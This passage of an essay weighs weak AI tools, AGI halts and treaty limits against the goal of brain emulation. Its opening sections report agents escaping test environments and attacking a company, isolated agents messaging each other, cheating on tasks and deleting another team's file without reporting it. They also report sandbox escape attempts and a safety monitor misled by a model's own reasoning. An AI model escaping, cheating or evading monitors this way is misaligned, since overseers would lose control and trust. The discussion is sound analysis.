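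Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. But other developers have had incidents too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents also took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation. The configuration error does not explain that case, because the British testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

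This shows that today's agents can do real damage over many hours without human help, and that weakness is not what normally prevents it. It doesn't prove that they could cause a catastrophe, which would take far more than breaking into a few companies. Anthropic expects better isolation, monitoring and training to prevent this from happening again. These are all safeguards or attempts to improve the models' goals, which a passively safe system would not need.

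Safeguards can fail too. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reviews its models' work would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

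Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Work on emulation would mostly be ordinary use of this kind, involving science and programming. But the company also ran simulated tests in software engineering, data engineering and machine learning. In these, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its isolated environment in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. The tests used tasks with no permitted solution, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents would try this in everyday work. The tests do show that agents sometimes try to escape even when they haven't been asked to act as hackers, and that the rate varies greatly between models.

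### How often agents cheat

An emulation project might have more trouble with agents that cheat than with agents that break into things. An agent cheats if it gets a good score, or appears to finish a task, without doing what people wanted. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often this happens across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among 20 models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs.

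In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The measured rates are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%.

Cheating rates measure how far people can trust an agent, not how weak it is. The rate can be high in a program too weak to endanger anyone and low in an agent far above d. A fall from 62.8% to 0.8% is therefore good news about training, but it does not make the agent passively safe.

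The cheating rates would still matter to an emulation project. If its agents completed 10,000 research tasks and cheated as often as in Gray Swan's tests, the best model would produce 80 bad results and the worst 6,280. Bad results do little harm where people can check the work quickly, for example by running a program. But in the search for update rules, one plausible but false result might lead a laboratory to waste a year on experiments.

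Cheating also happens outside Gray Swan's scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute looked for it in its own tests of what models can do and found it in all of them, as *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports. According to CyberScoop, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers blamed the way developers train them. If so, stronger agents won't necessarily be less honest. But a stronger agent can do more damage each time it cheats, so the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed the same.

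AI agents have also misbehaved outside formal tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived people. A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 reports from users. An AI classifier rated about 79% of these as negligible or minor and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about agents that follow instructions, so the collection cannot show how common misbehaviour is. It does suggest that most of the misbehaviour people notice is more annoying than dangerous.

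### Where might the danger threshold be?

More than a billion people use AI systems far stronger than those of 2022, and there has been no catastrophe. Christiano expected AI to become very useful before it became catastrophically dangerous, and this has held so far, even for the models that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. This suggests there is a wide range of capability in which AI is useful but not catastrophic, and an emulation project could work within that range.

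The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a catastrophe would have been if today's best agents were already above d. It may have been quite unlikely, because the threshold concerns what an AI could do with terrible goals, and developers try to give their models decent ones. A model above d with decent goals would have caused no catastrophe, so its record would look the same as that of a model below d.

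Suppose somebody thinks today's best agents are equally likely to be above or below d. Suppose also that using agents above d for a year has a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe. After a year without one, the probability that today's agents are above d falls only from 50% to 47%. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 90%, the probability would fall to 9%.

Malicious users provide a better test, because they supply the terrible goals themselves. Some of the billion users have presumably tried to get help with mass murder, but safeguards make this harder. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of getting past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance of getting past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Open-weight models provide the closest thing to a real test of passive safety, because anyone can download them and remove the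 safeguards. They have not led to a catastrophe either. This is fairly good evidence that those models are below d, at least in the hands of the people who have tried to misuse them, but it is weaker evidence about stronger models that only their developers can run.

Even if every existing system is below the threshold d, nobody knows by how much. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100, today's best agents are at 40, and people at first thought d equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Learning that d is above 40 raises its expected position from 50 to 70, which is reassuring. But it also raises the chance that d lies between 40 and 50 from 10% to 17%, so the next ten-point increase in capability looks more dangerous than it did at the start.

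If today's agents are below d, then any emulation task they can already do requires less capability than d, however far above them d is. The distance to d matters for tasks they cannot do yet, which may include the search for update rules. A project that waited for stronger agents to do those tasks would not know how much stronger they could get before reaching d.

Thousands of agents working together can do things that one cannot, so a single agent might be below d while a large team of identical agents is above it. The lack of disasters among people who each use a few agents is therefore weak evidence that a project running 30,000 would be safe.

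Nobody has measured d, but the incidents show that it is unsafe to ignore the goals of general agents. Today's agents may well be too weak to cause a catastrophe, but their developers cannot count on that and do not act as if they could.

### A narrow network or a general agent?

Narrow networks are enough for tracing, proofreading and the other work on images and recordings, and perhaps, with enough measurements, for fitting the update rules. A general agent is more useful for writing the software that joins the parts, designing faster microscopes, choosing which molecules to stain and working out why an experiment failed. Nobody has thousands of solved examples of these jobs to train a narrow network on.

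A laboratory may use an agent even where a narrow network would do, because an agent takes less work to set up. A narrow network like Autoproof's needs thousands of examples, and somebody has to design, train and test it. An agent might need only a page of instructions and a few examples.

Whether a narrow network or an agent is cheaper depends on how many decisions the task requires. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a network costs $500,000 to develop and a hundredth of a cent per decision to run, while an agent costs nothing to set up but one cent per decision. The agent is then cheaper for any task with fewer than about 50 million decisions. A million decisions would cost $10,000 with the agent and just over $500,000 with the network. A billion would cost $10 million with the agent and $600,000 with the network.

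Proofreading a human brain would take billions of decisions, so the narrow network would be both cheaper and safer than a general agent. Laboratories would be more tempted to use an agent for the many smaller tasks around proofreading, such as adapting software to a new microscope or sorting a few thousand damaged images. A laboratory that did this for every such task might end up with a general AI involved in nearly every step, without ever having decided to put one in charge.

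A developer may choose a more convenient AI over a safer one, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The company trained two versions, one of them with exercises that included impossible tasks, where the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic worried that these exercises might make the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version did only slightly worse in safety tests, so the company chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour. An emulation laboratory racing to finish before AGI would be under similar pressure to choose the more usable model, and would probably know less about AI safety.

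A compromise is to have an agent build the narrow network. Agents should be good at this, since training neural networks is a large part of the research Claude already does at Anthropic. People would keep back a set of neurons that experts had proofread, test the finished network on it, and then run the network for billions of decisions with the agent switched off. The test would expose an agent that had cheated by training the network on the test answers it could see. A rare flaw planted by the agent would be harder to find, so people would still have to trust the agent to some extent. The test also wouldn't work for update rules, because there are no known answers to keep back.

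## Would halting stronger AI make weak tools enough?

Weak tools fall short mainly because someone else is likely to build AGI first. Even if they cut the work on emulation from 60 years to 18.4, emulation would arrive after most forecast dates for AGI. A *halt*, meaning an enforced international stop or cap on developing more capable general AI, would remove that deadline for as long as it lasted, which could give researchers decades to finish emulation.

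A halt would stop all the other developers, as step 2 of Yudkowsky's argument requires. Governments would impose it with laws, inspectors and perhaps force, none of which needs AI. The emulated researchers would only have to solve alignment before the halt ended. If nobody used that time, the halt would only postpone the danger, so if anything here is pivotal, it is the halt together with a plan for using the time.

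This does not quite contradict Yudkowsky. Two laboratories may be evenly matched, but a government can arrest people and confiscate chips. *AGI Ruin* allowed for a complete worldwide stop, though Yudkowsky doubted it would happen.

### "Back off and augment"

Yudkowsky now campaigns for a halt, but he does not think time alone would be enough. When another writer said Yudkowsky believed theorists could solve alignment on paper, he replied that his message to humanity was "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop building AI and make themselves more intelligent first. He expects paper theories to fail, and he expects experiments on passively safe systems to fail too because their results may not hold for dangerous ones. Asked how augmented people would solve the problem, he said that any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment harder.

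He also doubts that extra time alone would help much. A comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes him saying he no longer believes that 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough without augmentation, because today's institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that ordinary researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible non-solution and kill everyone at the end.

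In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, makes the case for augmentation. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment researchers, like the alchemists who believed they were close to making gold, cannot tell when they are fooling themselves. In their view, people one or two steps beyond Einstein might learn to expect success only when they were going to succeed. They say augmentation cannot run alongside an AI race, because even augmented researchers would need years or decades.

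This position weakens the usual case for emulation. An accurate copy of a researcher has the researcher's blind spots. If a century of ordinary research would end with researchers confident in a wrong answer, fifty emulations of ordinary researchers running at high speed might just reach that answer sooner. Emulation would then be useful mainly as a starting point for augmentation. Programmers could save a copy of an emulated person, change something, and restore the copy if the change did harm, which surgeons cannot do with a living brain. But they would have to know what to change, which takes more understanding than copying.

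### What MIRI says about emulation

MIRI has said that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should pursue cognitive enhancement, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Soares has also suggested that researchers work on emulation or enhancement instead of AGI. So emulation has been one of MIRI's proposed ways to end a halt, but never the only one.

Emulation has been less prominent lately. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the book website's appeal to scientists and funders, lists reading on embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces, but has no heading for emulation. Yudkowsky and Soares call augmentation the most promising of several options, but say that whether it would work remains very uncertain.

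Genetic methods may not be faster. A child born in 2030 from a selected embryo would turn 25 in 2055. Emulation might arrive ten years earlier if weak tools cut the work to 18.4 years. Editing adults' genes could be much quicker, if it works. Every other route needs a halt lasting decades, but *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) describes Yudkowsky's plan as a way out for a world that has only "unstably delayed" AGI.

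### Which AI would a halt allow?

Yudkowsky and Soares would not ban all AI. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they accept exceptions for medical AI that has adequate oversight and avoids dangerous generality, and they would let people keep today's chatbots. Such an exception would cover narrow systems like AlphaFold, which models proteins, not people, and a program that traces neurons is narrower still. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement explicitly permits narrow applications, including scientific discovery.

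The website's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives figures. It limits the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train an AI:

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free, with no reporting |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the training first, and inspectors may monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless two-thirds of an executive council approve an exception |

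Sixteen H100 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations. Training the small networks that proofread brain maps would almost certainly take fewer operations than that, so laboratories could keep training them freely.

The emulation itself would have more trouble with the rules. The draft requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility, and djbinder estimates that one emulation would need 20,000. The draft also defines training as any process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". An emulation whose synapses change as it learns would arguably be training all the time. On djbinder's figures, it would perform between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so it would pass 10²⁴ operations after 12 to 39 days of life at human speed. The draft was presumably not written with emulations in mind, and the council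 could make an exception if someone asked for one.

MIRI's agreement would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips. This makes sense for a halt, but it would keep emulations expensive, because hopes of running them cheaply depend on better chips.

AI that has scientific ideas is a harder case than AI that traces neurons. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* describes a hypothetical single international project that uses AI for medicine and stops at the first sign of danger. A weak AI would read medical papers and translate only the facts into a special-purpose language. Developers would then train a second AI on those facts, so it would learn nothing about psychology, programming or the wider world. MIRI thinks such a system might produce cures for cancer before any warning sign appeared.

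But MIRI doubts the system would stay narrow. Facts about medicine reflect a larger world, so an AI that kept getting better at medicine would eventually start reasoning about that world. MIRI calls the project "extremely dangerous", trusts only a handful of people to run it, and would prefer not to try. The same reasoning applies to an AI that looks for the brain's update rules, and MIRI also lists human psychology among the subjects that make an AI dangerous sooner. Using the exception to fit curves to data from cells in dishes would be much safer.

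In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's full draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wanted a halt to begin before AI could automate much of AI research. They warned that after that point governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how developers train new ones. Claude already leads a good part of Anthropic's research, so a halt that began now might also have to restrict existing general research agents, which would be the most useful ones for the joining work.

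### Emulation against the collapse of the halt

A halt can end because a government withdraws, because a secret project succeeds, or because better methods make dangerous AI too easy to build. Suppose it collapses at a constant rate h per year. It then survives T years with probability

e^(−hT),

and lasts 1/h years on average. For an average life of 30 years, the chance that it survives the 60 years emulation might take without AI is e^(−60/30), or about 14%. If narrow tools cut the work to 18.4 years, the chance rises to e^(−18.4/30), or about 54%.

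All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows how long emulation would take or how long a halt would last, and the result depends heavily on both:

| Average life of the halt | Survives 60 years | Survives 18.4 years | Survives 6.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | under 1% | 3% | 27% |
| 10 years | under 1% | 16% | 52% |
| 30 years | 14% | 54% | 81% |
| 100 years | 55% | 83% | 94% |
| 300 years | 82% | 94% | 98% |

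Saving time matters most when the halt is likely to last a moderate length of time. If halts last five years on average, this one will probably collapse before emulation arrives, even with the tools. With an average of 300 years, emulation will probably arrive in time without them. If the tools cut the work from 60 years to 18.4, they help most when the average is about 35 years, so the 30-year example is close to their best case.

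The halt also has to last until the emulated researchers finish their work. If that takes ten years, the chances in the 30-year example fall to 39% with the tools and 10% without them.

The collapse rate is unlikely to stay constant. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ after about four years and 10²² after about eight, when anyone could train it without reporting it to inspectors. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips. Even so, a single invention could undo years of enforcement with little warning. They mention the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the required computation about sevenfold.

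On the other hand, a halt might grow more stable as governments got used to inspections and learned to trust each other. How much the tools help depends heavily on whether the risk of collapse rises or falls over time. If the collapse rate starts at 1% a year and rises by 0.2 percentage points every year, the halt has a 59% chance of lasting 18.4 years but only a 1.5% chance of lasting 60. If the rate starts at 6% and halves every ten years, the chances are 54% and 43%. The tools are nearly indispensable in the first case, but add only about 11 percentage points in the second, because a halt that survives its early years will probably last.

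Some halts would also end with notice. MIRI's draft requires a country to announce its withdrawal 12 months ahead. That would help a project that was about to finish, but not one that was ten years away.

### A halt after AGI

The memo by djbinder uses the same formula and reaches a far less encouraging figure. In its scenario, the halt begins after AGI exists, and AGI does most of the remaining work on emulation in T = 12 months. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would save about Δ = 0.3 months, because AGI would redo or improve on most of what people had achieved.

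If the halt collapses at a rate h per month, the extra chance of finishing in time is

e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hΔe^(−hT).

This is small when h is tiny, because the halt would have lasted anyway, and when h is large, because the halt would have collapsed either way. It is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With the memo's numbers, that is 0.3/(12e), or about 0.9%.

The two results differ so much mainly because the tools in the first example save 69% of the project's time (41.6 years out of 60), while the $100 million saves 2.5% (0.3 months out of 12). For a given share of time saved, the best possible gain is the same whether the project lasts months or decades. Tools that saved only 2.5% of a 60-year project could also add no more than about 0.9 percentage points.

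Another difference is that the first example compares a world with all the narrow tools to a world with none, while the memo considers one grant in a field that other people also fund. The memo's most generous estimate is that twenty years of spending across the whole field would save three months. That could raise the chance of finishing in time by up to about 11 percentage points.

In the memo's case, moreover, governments would still have to trust an AGI with the neuroscience after stopping the development of anything stronger. An AGI is not a weak AI, and it may well be above the danger threshold, so Yudkowsky's argument applies to it in full. Whether weak tools are enough matters only if the halt comes earlier, while people still have to do most of the thinking.

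### Could emulated people be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" because even very intelligent people have the same basic motives as everyone else. They have modest biological augmentation in mind. Critics doubt that the description would still fit an emulated person whom programmers had made far more intelligent. One wrote that anyone who fears machines smarter than people should also be uncomfortable with people of IQ 300 who still have ordinary drives for status.

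Others worry more about accidents than ambition. One argued that even the nicest person, if made superintelligent and run for millions of subjective years, could destroy humanity through a failed physics experiment. An opponent replied that greater intelligence should also make people better at foreseeing such mistakes. He or she added that programmers could upload many people with different values and improve them all slowly, so that none gained much power over the others. The critic answered that it might be hard to hold people to that plan if they were smarter than their supervisors.

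The accident story is remote at the speeds djbinder considers feasible, because a million subjective years would take 200,000 calendar years at five times human speed. Copying is a more immediate concern. A thousand copies of one person would share that person's flaws and might act together in a way that a thousand colleagues would not. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an augmented group might try to seize power. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in well-designed institutions. Safety would then depend on goals and safeguards, so an augmented emulation, like a strong AI, would not be passively safe.

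Emulation research could also weaken the halt that protects it. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* estimates that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would not survive a new kind of AI that needed far less computation, and discovering the brain's learning rules might lead to one. In the 30-year example, however, the research would cancel the benefit of finishing in 18.4 years instead of 60 only if it raised the collapse rate from 3.3% to about 10.9% a year. That is a large increase for one line of research to cause, though a single leaked discovery could be enough.

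### What governments are being asked to do

At the end of 2026, no government has agreed to anything close to such a halt, but calls to slow AI down have become common. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants governments to be able to block risky training and proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

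*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals by members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

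These proposals target the most capable general models, and as described, none seems to restrict a network that traces neurons. They are more likely to affect the general agents that a laboratory might use for planning, since a regulator could delay or block those agents' successors. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* argues that limits on computing power would help narrow tools, because companies would put more effort into smaller, specialised systems.

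The proposals in Washington would delay AGI by far too little for emulation to arrive first. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2035 and emulation in 2048, the delay would have to last 13 years. Amodei's 90-day wait would have to apply to more than 50 successive models to add up to that.

*AI 2040*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes a longer delay. It describes how decisions by the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the whole plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's researchers think people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. Emulation would arrive seven years before 2040 if it took 6.5 years from now, but too late if it took 18.4.

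*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* also describes a slowdown rather than a halt, and the economy might still double every year under it. Growth that fast would require AI much stronger than today's. Such AI might finish emulation quickly, but it would no longer be a weak tool.

Only a few proposals fit what emulation needs. The halt MIRI proposes could last for decades. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports on a public statement calling for a prohibition with no end date, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025. They also explain why half measures would fail. An American pause alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up,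 and an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years.

### Who would pay for emulation?

A halt would give emulation time but no money. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and djbinder puts its funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A $30 billion project spread over 18.4 years would cost about $1.6 billion a year, roughly fifty times as much. Companies are unlikely to pay for it. Governments might if they saw emulation as the way to end the halt safely, but the drafts do not treat it that way. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after years of proven success in alignment research, and the draft treaty invites voluntary contributions for alignment, interpretability and beneficial uses of safe AI, but neither sets money aside for emulation.

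People may be easier to find. Scher and colleagues estimate that between a few thousand and tens of thousands of people have the skills for the AI research they would restrict. MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work after the Cold War, as a model for dealing with them. If 5% of 10,000 such researchers moved to emulation, the field would double. They would be well suited to writing tracing software and fitting models, but not to staining tissue or growing neurons. A few might be tempted to apply what they learned about the brain to AI.

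Some supporters of emulation want to start training people before any halt begins. An early start would matter little if the halt lasted a century, but a fragile halt would leave no time to build a field from almost nothing. In the 30-year example, the chance of finishing before the halt collapsed would fall from 54% to 46% if the first five years were spent on recruitment and training.
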